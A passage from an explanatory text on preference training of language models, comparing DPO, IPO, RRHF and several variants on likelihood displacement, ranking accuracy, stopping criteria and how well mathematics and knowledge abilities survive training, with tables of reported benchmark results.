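Yan and colleagues tested their account on the 13-billion and 33-billion-parameter versions of Baichuan2, a Chinese and English language model. They trained both on mathematics problems with DPO and varied whether the responses came from the model itself ("on-policy") or from elsewhere ("off-policy").

For the on-policy data, the 33-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4 chose the best and worst after being shown the correct solution. For the off-policy data, the preferred answers were the dataset's own solutions, and another model, Qwen, wrote the rejected ones. The table shows the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two sets of problems.

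| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | 13B model | 33B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Fully on-policy data gave the best results for both models, and log-probabilities also fell most slowly in those runs. Yan and colleagues concluded that the slower fall protected the model. Their toy experiments support this, since the probability of a rejected response took longer to approach zero when it started higher.

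The larger model does not fit this account neatly. Fully off-policy data came second for that model and improved on the starting model, although the theory predicts that it would be among the worst choices. The four datasets also differed in the quality and style of their answers, which could affect the results even without displacement. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on samples from a larger model in the same family, so its "on-policy" data were only approximately on-policy.

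It is easier to measure displacement than to show that it caused a bad result. A drop in the preferred response's probability is harmless if that probability moves to a better answer, but damaging if it moves to nonsense. Developers can't distinguish these cases from the preferred response's likelihood alone, so they also have to read or score what the model writes.

### Ranking accuracy

Even if both responses become less likely, the policy could still rank them correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures this with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Most of the released models it tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

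The effect of DPO is clearest for two models tested both before and after it. The table uses AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human votes on each pair. The "ideal" column gives the study's estimate of what a perfect DPO solution would achieve, taken as the median across several values of β.

| Model and measure | Before DPO | After DPO | Ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B, full log-probability | 41.5% | 42.1% | 99% |
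| Zephyr-7B, length-corrected | 54.5% | 54.3% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 7B, full log-probability | 41.9% | 42.1% | 99% |
| Tülu 2 7B, length-corrected | 53.2% | 53.4% | 97% |

DPO hardly changed the rankings on this dataset. Scores below 50% partly reflect length, because preferred responses tend to be longer, and a longer response has a lower total probability. These models may not have trained on similar pairs, so the table shows how well their rankings carry over to new data.

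The researchers therefore also trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on the Helpful and Harmless data, with three random seeds for each. When the validation loss (the loss on held-out pairs) was at its lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the gap between the two responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the models had begun to overfit.

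The reason is that DPO rewards a change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability that is higher than the chosen response's by c. The policy ranks the pair correctly only when h reaches c, which requires the DPO loss on that pair to fall to −log σ(βc). With β at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.693 and must fall to 0.598 if c is 2, to 0.371 if c is 8 and to 0.007 if c is 50. In the experiments, the pairs that were hardest to learn were also much longer than the easy ones, which gives the gap in log-probability more tokens over which to build up.

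IPO has a similar threshold. If c is smaller than the target gap 1/(2τ), any loss of at most

(1/(2τ) − c)²

guarantees the right order. In the earlier worked example, the rejected response led by 2 and the target was 5, so the loss had to fall from 25 to 9. If c exceeds the target, IPO stops before correcting the pair, as noted earlier, whereas DPO would eventually correct it if training continued for long enough. The study suggests setting a separate margin for each pair according to the reference model's lead.

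This obstacle does not arise in RRHF, because its ranking term compares the policy's scores directly. RRHF improved ranking accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, but the later study did not test it, so there is no direct comparison with that study's DPO runs.

A model's ranking accuracy can improve while its writing gets worse. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* also follows Pythia-2.8B through an epoch of DPO, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses at each checkpoint. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. In runs that gave the reference model more weight in the loss, the two measures kept moving together.

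### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping is the easiest response to over-optimisation, but the usual signal to stop, a rise in test loss, is unreliable. In the Pythia-2.8B run, the win rate was already falling while the test loss was still improving, so a developer who waited for the loss to rise would have stopped too late.

Rafailov and colleagues also found across their runs that, for DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had much relation to the win rate. For IPO, accuracy was weakly linked to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. Within any one model size, the two had no clear relationship.

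The developer therefore has to generate responses at several checkpoints and have people or a strong model judge them. This adds back some of the sampling that offline methods avoid, though far less than PPO requires. A few hundred prompts are too few to locate the peak exactly, but the fitted curve is fairly flat near its top, so a small error makes little difference.

Training a separate reward model is less erratic than training with DPO. Yan and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same preference data, starting from the 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs improved steadily, while DPO's fluctuated. A reward model can change one response's score without having to change the others, whereas a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others.

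### Changing β during training

Yan and colleagues proposed giving the two responses different strengths, a method they called Flex-DPO:

Flex-DPO loss = −log σ(β₊ log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β₋ log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])

With β₋ below β₊, lowering the rejected response's probability reduces the loss less, and an equal drop in both responses' log-probabilities now raises it. In Case B, where DPO's loss improved, the Flex-DPO loss with β₊ at 0.1 and β₋ at 0.01 would rise from 0.693 to 0.913, so training would push against the change. However, the partition function no longer cancels, so the loss can no longer be derived from the RLHF objective.

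The best value of β₋ depended on the task. With β₊ fixed at 0.1, the model wrote the best Chinese poetry when β₋ was about 0.08, and its poetry got worse at lower values. For mathematics, a β₋ of 0.01 worked better than ordinary DPO. Yan and colleagues reported that Flex-DPO also beat IPO and SLiC on the mathematics tests. Ordinary DPO beat both on poetry, so resisting displacement did not guarantee better results.

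*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β separately for each pair. The method tests whether a slightly smaller β, β/(1 + ε), or a slightly larger one, β/(1 − ε), would separate the two responses more clearly. With β at 0.1 and ε at 0.01, these values are about 0.099 and 0.101.

Training a new model for each alternative would be far too expensive. Lee and colleagues instead estimated the alternatives from the token logits of the two models already in use:

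Smaller β: (1 + ε) × policy logits − ε × reference logits

Larger β: (1 − ε) × policy logits + ε × reference logits

The smaller β exaggerates what the policy has learned, and the larger one moves the policy back towards the reference model. ε-DPO uses the smaller value for a pair if the preferred response's lead grows steadily as β falls, and the larger value if the lead grows as β rises. Otherwise, it keeps β unchanged. The average of the chosen values becomes the starting β for the next step.

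Pairs that received a larger β tended to be those on which the policy was least certain. A larger β also strengthens DPO's update when the gap is small, so the method concentrates on these pairs. An earlier method, β-DPO, set β for a whole batch at a time and did the reverse, using larger values when the implicit reward already separated the responses by a wide margin.

### Moving the reference model

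Another approach, TR-DPO, which Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed in 2024, updates the reference model during training. The "hard" version replaces the reference model with the current policy at fixed intervals. The "soft" version gradually moves the reference model's weights towards the policy's.

The DPO loss flattens as the gap grows. The method addresses this by replacing the reference model, which resets h to zero and returns DPO's coefficient to β/2. As in the repeated rounds of IPO described earlier, the loss then limits only the distance from the latest reference model.

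The table compares these methods on Llama-3-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback prompts. Lee and colleagues took every figure except their own from other papers.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | Not reported |
| TR-DPO, hard updates | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| TR-DPO, soft updates | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
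| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

All the variants beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, though TR-DPO's gain was much larger before the correction for length. On Mistral-Instruct, ε-DPO raised the length-controlled score from 26.8% to 35.6%, but it raised the Arena-Hard score only from 16.3% to 17.2%, below RRHF's 18.1%. Small differences are hard to interpret because the baselines are copied, and the research groups may not have tuned their methods equally.

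A fairer test of over-optimisation compares win rates at the same KL divergence. Lee and colleagues did this with a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the Helpful and Harmless data, training with each method at four values of β. Both versions of TR-DPO took the model further from the original than DPO did, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL divergence. ε-DPO also reached a higher best win rate than DPO. Updating the reference model can improve a chat score, but here it did so by letting the trained model move further from the original.

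On Llama-3-Instruct, Lee and colleagues also tested ε-DPO every 0.2 epochs. KL divergence and win rate increased together, and a larger ε made both rise faster, although it tended to lower the win rate at the start. The early peak in the Pythia experiments therefore does not always occur. The ε-DPO runs used a stronger starting model, different data and a changing β, any of which could have delayed the peak.

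### What RRHF's SFT term supplies

Adding an SFT loss to DPO is the most direct way to stop preferred responses from losing probability. Yan and colleagues showed why with the loss

−log σ(βh) − γ log π(y_w | x)

DPO's gradient on the preferred response shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows, but the second term, a likelihood term with coefficient γ, still raises the preferred response's probability. Meta used a similar term for Llama 3.

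RRHF has had this term from the start, with γ fixed at 1, so it already has the most direct guard against displacement.

The SFT term does not keep the policy near its starting point, so it does not replace the other remedies. RRHF has no β to adapt and no reference model to update. The SimPO and ORPO experiments suggest that a heavily weighted likelihood term can reduce quality even while it prevents displacement.

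RRHF therefore still depends on early stopping, and finding the point of best quality would require an independent judge at each checkpoint.

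## Whether abilities from pre-training survive

A model can write better chat answers after preference training and still have become worse at arithmetic. Retention is the extent to which it keeps its earlier accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so a developer has to run the same tests before and after training. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, express the loss as a single number, averaged over M tests that the training did not target:

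forgetting = (1/M) Σ_j [accuracy on test j before training − accuracy on test j after]

An average like this can hide a serious loss, because a gain on one test offsets a drop on another.

Retaining abilities is also different from staying close to the reference model in KL divergence, which developers measure on particular prompts, usually ones similar to the training prompts. Suppose the reference model completes "2 + 2 =" with 4 90% of the time and with 5 otherwise. If training raises the share of 5 to 60%, the most likely answer becomes wrong, although the KL divergence on that prompt is only 0.75 nats. If training instead teaches the model to open every reply with a phrase the reference model would write once in a billion replies, the KL divergence is at least 20.7 nats, but the model may still get every sum right.

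### Fluent text is weak evidence

The RRHF experiments reported perplexity under GPT-2 medium, which is only indirect evidence of whether abilities from pre-training survive. This perplexity measures fluency, so a well-written answer with an arithmetic error can still score very well.

When Yuan and colleagues started from Alpaca, perplexity hardly changed, going from 14.3 before training to 14.8 after RRHF with diverse beam search and 14.4 with top-p sampling. They suggested that LLaMA's perplexity rose so sharply with diverse beam search because the model had no instruction tuning, but that can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary beam search caused no such rise in LLaMA.

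Perplexity is also an erratic measure. The preferred responses in the Helpful and Harmless data had a perplexity of 21.5 and the rejected ones 121.3, although their average reward-model scores differed by only 0.24. The Alpaca figures make it unlikely that RRHF left the model writing garbled text, but they don't show whether it could still do arithmetic.

### Knowledge mostly survives, mathematics often does not

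Meng and colleagues ran six standard tests on the models from their comparison of nine losses. Each table cell gives accuracy first on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and then on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems for which the model must write out a solution.

| Setting | Before training | RRHF | IPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
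| Mistral-Base | 60.1 / 28.1 | 57.4 / 4.8 | 60.2 / 27.1 | 58.5 / 21.8 | 59.2 / 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 60.4 / 40.5 | 59.8 / 37.8 | 60.2 / 39.4 | 60.5 / 40.3 | 60.5 / 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 64.9 / 46.3 | 64.7 / 44.3 | 64.4 / 22.7 | 64.3 / 38.7 | 64.0 / 31.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 67.1 / 68.7 | 67.2 / 66.1 | 66.5 / 58.2 | 66.9 / 49.8 | 65.6 / 50.7 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 1.9 points, and changes of less than about four points could come from the choice of problems. The only larger changes are the drops for DPO in every setting except Mistral-Instruct, for IPO in the two Llama settings, and for RRHF on Mistral-Base. RRHF's other three changes are too small to establish individually, but all are drops, of 2.0 to 2.7 points. A second training run with the same settings might also have given different scores, and the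 table can't be used to estimate this variation because it reports only one trained model per cell.

None of the three objectives is clearly the best at preserving abilities from pre-training. Across the four settings, GSM8K scores fell by an average of 7.7 points with RRHF, 8.3 with DPO and 9.0 with IPO. Each objective had one very large drop, and IPO's was in a different setting from RRHF's and DPO's. IPO's finite target was supposed to keep the policy near the reference model, but Llama-3-Base still lost half its score when trained with IPO.

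Mistral-Base trained with RRHF gave the strangest result, solving only 63 of the 1,319 math problems. Its scores also dropped on tests beyond mathematics, by six points on ARC, a test of school science, and by nearly three on MMLU.

MMLU scores changed much less. On Mistral-Base they fell by 2.7 points with RRHF and 1.6 with DPO. Every other change for the three losses was under 0.7 points, which is within the noise even for a test with about 14,000 questions. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, usually went up. DPO raised the score by 12.7 points on Mistral-Base, so its average over the six tests rose from 57.3 to 59.2 even though its mathematics score fell by more than a fifth. UltraFeedback's raters scored truthfulness, so the gain probably came from the preference training and is little evidence of what the model kept from pre-training.

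Meng and colleagues suggested that the drop in mathematics could come from the training data, the settings, or a mismatch in the chat template, which marks where each turn of a conversation begins. A mismatch could lower a model's score even if it can still solve the problems. They also pointed to likelihood displacement, which is particularly harmful in mathematics because a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by a single token.

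### The same recipe with a different result

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same recipe as the Mistral-Base setting, and their DPO model got better at mathematics. They compared DPO and IPO with KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and CPO, which drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT term. They also tried all four losses directly on the pre-trained model, without SFT.

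| Method | MMLU, SFT first | GSM8K, SFT first | MMLU, no SFT | GSM8K, no SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 60.9 | 26.8 | | |
| DPO | 59.9 | 30.6 | 63.1 | 36.0 |
| IPO | 59.9 | 31.3 | 62.4 | 19.9 |
| KTO | 59.5 | 34.7 | 62.3 | 42.2 |
| CPO | 59.1 | 27.9 | 62.6 | 34.2 |

Applied after SFT, DPO raised the GSM8K score by 3.9 points and IPO by 4.6. Both gains are about as large as chance could produce, and the difference between them could easily be chance. Only KTO's gain of 8 points is clearly larger. But in Meng and colleagues' version of the same experiment, DPO lowered the score by 6.4 points. The two DPO results differ by about ten points, which is too much to explain by noise in the test.

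The training settings are the most likely cause. Saeidi and colleagues used a β of 0.1 throughout, whereas Meng and colleagues also tried 0.01 and 0.05, and found that smaller values gave better chat scores on this model. A smaller β constrains the policy less, which might have made it worse at mathematics. On the other hand, Saeidi and colleagues used batches of 8 rather than 128, so they made about 16 times as many updates. Neither group measured GSM8K while varying only one of these settings, so the explanation remains a guess.

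The results for the models that skipped SFT are harder to interpret, because the study gives no scores for the pre-trained Mistral-7B. All four models scored 2.6 to 3.5 points higher on MMLU than models trained with the same losses after SFT. Preference training is unlikely to have raised their scores that much, so SFT had probably lowered the other models' scores before preference training began.

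IPO without SFT had the study's worst score on GSM8K, the mathematics test, and scored only 3.1 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Yet its 68.0% on ARC was the study's best, and its MMLU score was normal. ARC and MMLU supply the possible answers and check which one the model assigns the highest probability, while GSM8K and MT-Bench require the model to write. This model seems to have kept its knowledge but lost some of its ability to put an answer into words. A developer who ran only multiple-choice tests would have missed this.

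DPO and IPO apparently left Mistral-Instruct about as truthful as it was before. Saeidi and colleagues, who also trained this model, reported that preference training greatly improved its truthfulness, with DPO scoring 68.2% on TruthfulQA and IPO 67.0%, against 49.5% for the baseline. But their baseline was Mistral-Instruct after further SFT on UltraChat. Meng and colleagues tested Mistral-Instruct itself and got 66.8%, so the extra SFT had apparently made the model much less truthful.

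The same comparison makes DPO look worse on mathematics. Mistral-Instruct scored 40.5% on GSM8K in Meng and colleagues' tests, while Saeidi and colleagues' DPO model scored 33.6% and their IPO model scored 38.1%. The 2.4-point gap for IPO means little, because two laboratories can run the same test slightly differently.

*Insights into Alignment* also reports one average incorrectly. DPO after SFT averages 68.3% on seven reasoning tests, not the printed 65.6%, which puts it above the SFT model's 66.1% rather than slightly below. Most of the improvement over the SFT model comes from one test, in which the model judges whether statements about sport are plausible.

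The researchers also varied the amount of preference data, from about a thousand pairs to the full set, and every method did best on MT-Bench with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. These results cover only chat quality, so they don't show whether such short training also protects other abilities.

### Does a reference model protect abilities?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the common claim that losses like SimPO, which have no reference model as an anchor, give the policy more freedom to drift or collapse. If so, models trained with a reference model should keep more of their mathematical ability.

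The nine losses that Meng and colleagues tested allow a rough check. DPO, IPO, KTO and R-DPO (DPO with a penalty on length) use a reference model and have no SFT term. RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO have an SFT term and no reference model, and SimPO has neither. The table gives each group's average GSM8K score.

| Setting | Before training | Reference model | SFT term | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
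| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 34.9 | 47.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 52.2 | 66.2 | 50.7 |

In both Llama settings, every method with an SFT term scored higher than every method without one. The methods with a reference model did only slightly better than SimPO. Meng and colleagues thought models trained with ORPO kept their mathematical ability because of its SFT term.

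But this comparison is unfair, because the methods with an SFT term also learned less from the preferences, and a method that barely changes a model will do well on any test of retention. On Llama-3-Instruct, these methods raised the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 26% to between 27% and 31%. Across the nine methods in that setting, the correlation between AlpacaEval score and GSM8K score is −0.91. It is also negative in the other three settings, though much weaker on Mistral-Base (−0.19).

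It is better to compare methods that reached about the same chat quality. Meng and colleagues did not do this, but their results include eight pairs of methods that scored less than two points apart on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In each pair, only one method uses a reference model.

| Setting | With reference model | GSM8K | Without reference model | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
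| Mistral-Base | IPO | 27.1 | RRHF | 4.8 |
| Mistral-Base | IPO | 27.1 | SLiC-HF | 33.7 |
| Mistral-Base | KTO | 38.5 | RRHF | 4.8 |
| Mistral-Base | KTO | 38.5 | ORPO | 42.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | DPO | 40.3 | RRHF | 37.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | KTO | 38.8 | RRHF | 37.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | KTO | 38.8 | SLiC-HF | 39.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | KTO | 57.0 | RRHF | 66.1 |

In four of the eight pairs, the method with a reference model retained more mathematical ability than the method without one, and in the other four it retained less. Its two large leads are both over the same RRHF model, trained from Mistral-Base, whose mathematics score collapsed. On Llama-3-Instruct, RRHF retained nine points more in mathematics than KTO, which uses a reference model.

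There is no sign in these pairs that a reference model protects mathematics better than an SFT term does. They can't be used to test whether a reference model is better than having neither, because SimPO, which has neither, had chat scores too high to match with any of the others. The pairs also overlap, and nobody tuned the models for this comparison. A proper test would train models with each method at several strengths and compare the curves of chat quality against lost accuracy.

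### On-policy data and KL divergence

Most of the evidence in 2025 research on forgetting came from reinforcement learning and SFT on tasks where a program can check the answer. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks such as MMLU and the programming test HumanEval. Models trained with reinforcement learning improved on the new task with almost no loss on the other benchmarks. SFT models reached similar scores on the new task but forgot much more.

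Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to KL divergence, measured on prompts from the new task. They first used a toy problem small enough to train to the end. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so many different policies could achieve a perfect score.

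The choice among those policies matters a good deal. Suppose the network gives even digits 80% of the probability for a picture of an 8, including 5% for the digit 4. If it drops the odd digits and keeps the even ones in proportion, it becomes fully correct, with a KL divergence from the starting network of log(1/0.8), or 0.22. If it always answers 4, it is also fully correct, but the KL divergence is log(1/0.05), or 3.0. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it reinforces answers the network already gives, while SFT learns whichever solution its labels specify.

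KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. When the researchers worked out the labels that would reach full accuracy with the least KL divergence, a network trained on them with SFT forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, so it is a useful warning sign but can't replace the ability tests.

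Their measure, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the starting model's responses, while the penalty in RLHF averages over the trained policy's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the two directions in terms of which distribution supplies the samples. The choice of direction made little difference in the toy problem, where the RLHF direction explained 93%.

None of these main experiments used DPO, IPO or RRHF. The nearest was an offline loss that Shenfeld and colleagues called SimPO, although it had no length normalisation:

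−log σ(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) − 1)

This loss is DPO with β set to 1 and a fixed margin in place of the reference model. On the science questions, it caused about as much forgetting as SFT, while two reinforcement-learning methods caused less, including one that never trained on wrong answers. The researchers concluded that training on fresh samples from the policy protects old abilities, and that learning from bad examples does not. DPO's gradient has the same direction as this loss's for each of the two responses and differs only in size, so DPO would probably cause similar forgetting on the same data, though this is an inference and the reference model could change the amount.

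Chen and colleagues reached much the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. They compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Models trained with GRPO forgot less, and including a KL penalty made little difference except when Llama was trained to follow precise instructions. This is further evidence against attributing retention to the reference model, at least when the policy trains on its own fresh samples.

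One of their SFT baselines trained on correct responses that were sampled once from the starting model, before training, but it still forgot substantially more than GRPO did for a similar gain. This matters for offline preference training because Yuan and colleagues also sampled once from the starting model for RRHF, as did Meng and colleagues in their Instruct settings. DPO lost 19 points on Llama-3-Instruct after training on data of that kind.

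### Remedies

The clearest remedy from Chen and colleagues is to sample new responses at the start of each epoch, which greatly reduced forgetting in SFT and took less compute than sampling at every step. The repeated rounds of RRHF and DPO described earlier are close to this procedure, but those experiments measured reward, safety and programming, not whether the models kept their other abilities.

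A lower learning rate also helps. When Chen and colleagues cut the rate for SFT from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, the model forgot less, but it never reached the same score on the new task, even with ten epochs instead of two. Preference training already uses much lower rates. Meng and colleagues searched between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, and their models still got worse at mathematics. SimPO's declines were largest in the two Llama settings, which also had its highest learning rates, but because the model differed too, the effect of the rate can't be isolated.

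Yuan and colleagues trained RRHF with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, at least 20 times the rate used in these benchmark tests, and for three epochs instead of one. RRHF's fairly good GSM8K scores in three of the four settings may therefore not hold for a model trained as they recommended.

Adding an SFT term to SimPO's loss, which lacks one, improved its mathematics but lowered its chat scores. Meng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an SFT term calibrated against the reference model maintained mathematics scores. A developer can give the term a small weight, and the right weight depends on how much chat quality the developer is willing to lose for better mathematics.

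Ouyang and colleagues' remedy of mixing in ordinary pre-training text is easy to apply to DPO, IPO and RRHF, because a term for the likelihood of that text can be added to any of the three losses. But their evidence is for PPO, and the benefit could be quite different in size for an offline method.

Other remedies limit how far the weights can move. Low-rank adapters leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones, and weight averaging blends the trained model with the one it started from. But in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy problem, three measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, so a developer who uses either method still needs to test the finished model. Saeidi and colleagues trained all the weights without adapters, and after SFT their DPO and IPO models lost only about one point on MMLU.
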